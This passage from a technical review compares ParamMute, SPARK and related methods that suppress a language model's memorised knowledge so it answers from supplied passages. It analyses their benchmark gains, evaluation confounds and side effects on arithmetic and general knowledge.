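SPARK improves results on ConFiQA, which rewards accepting false facts, even though nearly half of SPARK's training examples reward the model for keeping a correct memorised answer when the passage is wrong. This is probably because many of the wrong passages in training contained no answer to the question, whereas ConFiQA's passages contain one. The gates may have learned to respond to whether the passage offers an answer, which is useful but doesn't help a model tell a true passage from a false one.

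ParamMute's 69.8 and SPARK's 26.7 on ConFiQA can't be compared, because the methods ran on different models and exact match is a much stricter measure than context recall, which can count a longer reply as correct if it contains the right answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests with irrelevant passages, the unmodified Llama 3 8B averaged 60.7% context recall but only 12.4% exact matches. Ordinary fine-tuning raised context recall by 8 points and exact matches by about 51, mostly by teaching the model to give short answers. Shorter answers could also explain some of SPARK's gain on ConFiQA.

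### Whether the same layers matter in other models

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern of neuron activity in Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B as in Llama 3 8B. They didn't mute any layers in the two larger models, so their results don't show whether muting them would change the answers.

A recurring pattern also doesn't mean that the same layers will work in every model. The relevant layers, about 60% to 85% of the way through the network, are roughly layers 38 to 54 of 64 in Qwen2.5 32B and layers 48 to 68 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers, so layers 19 to 26 don't exist in it. The relative depth, or the procedure for finding the layers, might carry over.

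They applied the full method, including training, to nine models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows five of these models before and after the method was applied.

| Model | Context recall, own benchmark | Memory recall, own benchmark | Context recall, ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.4 → 49.8 | 9.6 → 6.2 | 32.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 → 68.5 | 10.8 → 6.7 | 15.4 → 71.1 |
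| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.6 → 56.2 | 10.5 → 6.3 | 50.7 → 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8 → 65.8 | 13.5 → 6.3 | 24.8 → 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 62.1 → 68.1 | 15.3 → 6.1 | 7.9 → 71.7 |

All nine models improved on every measure, but Huang and colleagues compared them only with versions that had not been fine-tuned. In Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning alone produced nearly all the gain in context recall. Memory recall on their own benchmark also ended at nearly the same level in every model, between 6.1% and 6.7%, after starting between 9.6% and 15.3%. Training on the same kind of questions would readily explain this, since ordinary fine-tuning alone brought Llama 3 8B down to 6.8%.

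The benchmark depends on Llama 3 8B's memory. If Huang and colleagues used the same version for every model, a Qwen model's memory recall score measures how often it repeats Llama's mistakes rather than its own.

### What full muting does to arithmetic

ParamMute's most serious known side effect is a drop in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 64% to 10%. These problems state the numbers needed to solve them, so the drop mostly reflects a loss of the ability to work through a calculation. That ability is also in the weights, but it isn't a memorised fact that could contradict a retrieved passage.

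The model scored close to chance on GPQA's science questions even without muting, so those questions can't show whether muting preserved factual recall. A better test would use ordinary factual questions that the unmodified model answers well, asked without a passage.

The benchmarks' formats may also exaggerate the contrast. On GSM8K, the model writes out its reasoning, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. Suppose every problem took ten steps. A model that got each step right 95.6% of the time would solve 64% of the problems, while one that got each step right 79.4% of the time would solve only 10%. On GPQA, the model picks one of four options. Muting could therefore do moderate damage to many kinds of processing, and this damage would show up clearly only when errors accumulate.

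Results on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, suggest that muting can also harm the ability ParamMute is meant to improve, answering from supplied text. With the layers off, the model scored about five points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper presents CoQA as a test without context, but its questions are about a given passage, and many are follow-ups that make no sense without it. The model probably had the passage, since a score near 50% would be hard to reach by guessing. If so, full muting made the model worse at answering from a passage in conversation, even though it had helped with single questions.

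Turning the layers halfway back on, at λ = 0.5, recovers about 83% of the GSM8K score that full muting removed. An intermediate setting might therefore keep most of the model's arithmetic and still reduce memorised answers. The published results don't show whether it would, because Huang and colleagues didn't test both abilities in the same model at an intermediate setting. For the arithmetic tests, they trained the model with the layers off and changed λ afterwards, whereas for the faithfulness tests they used the same λ in training and testing.

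### What SPARK does to general knowledge

SPARK does much less harm on MMLU, the only general test its developers report. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the scores before and after training the gates.

| Model | Original | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.19 | 47.13 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.24 | 59.04 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.79 | 74.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.03 | 46.28 |
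| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.58 | 60.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.20 | 68.21 |

The largest loss is 1.2 points, in Qwen3 1.7B, where fine-tuning all the parameters lowered the score by 5.1 points. In the other five models, the change is 0.25 points or less. Most of these scores, unlike those on GPQA, are far above chance, so a serious loss of knowledge would be visible.

The likely reason is that SPARK changes little, since the original weights stay frozen and training penalises large changes.

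MMLU is multiple-choice, like GPQA, so it could still miss the kind of damage that ParamMute caused. SPARK's developers didn't test their models on GSM8K or any similar task with long written reasoning. The loss in Qwen3 1.7B was largest in science and mathematics subjects (1.7 points), which makes such a test more worthwhile.

### Long answers and questions that need both sources

The tests of whether models follow a passage under PH3, ParamMute and SPARK use questions with short answers, usually a name, date or phrase. In a summary or long explanation, suppression affects every word the model writes, including those that depend on background knowledge. ParamMute's results on GSM8K suggest that errors could also accumulate in these longer answers.

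Related methods provide only limited evidence on longer text. AARF's published comparison doesn't separate results for news summaries from those for other tasks. The CoRect paper reports better summaries, but CoRect doesn't mute whole layers, so its results are weak evidence about methods that do.

Suppression could cause a different problem when a question needs both the passage and the model's memory. Suppose a passage states that a company has moved its headquarters from Milan to Lyon, and the user asks which country the headquarters are in. The model has to take "Lyon" from the passage and recall that Lyon is in France. Removing the components that recall "Milan" would help with the first step, but the model might need the same components for the second.

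Jin and colleagues leave to future work the questions that require both the passage and the model's memory. HotpotQA's multi-step questions don't test this either, because Huang and colleagues made sure that the passages contained enough information to answer them. SPARK's tests include questions that require memory, but the passage in those cases is wrong or irrelevant, so the model never needs both sources.

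Researchers could build a suitable test from existing two-step questions by putting a new first fact in the passage and leaving out the second, so that the model has to recall it. A method that blocks only the outdated answer should raise the score, while one that weakens recall in general should lower it.
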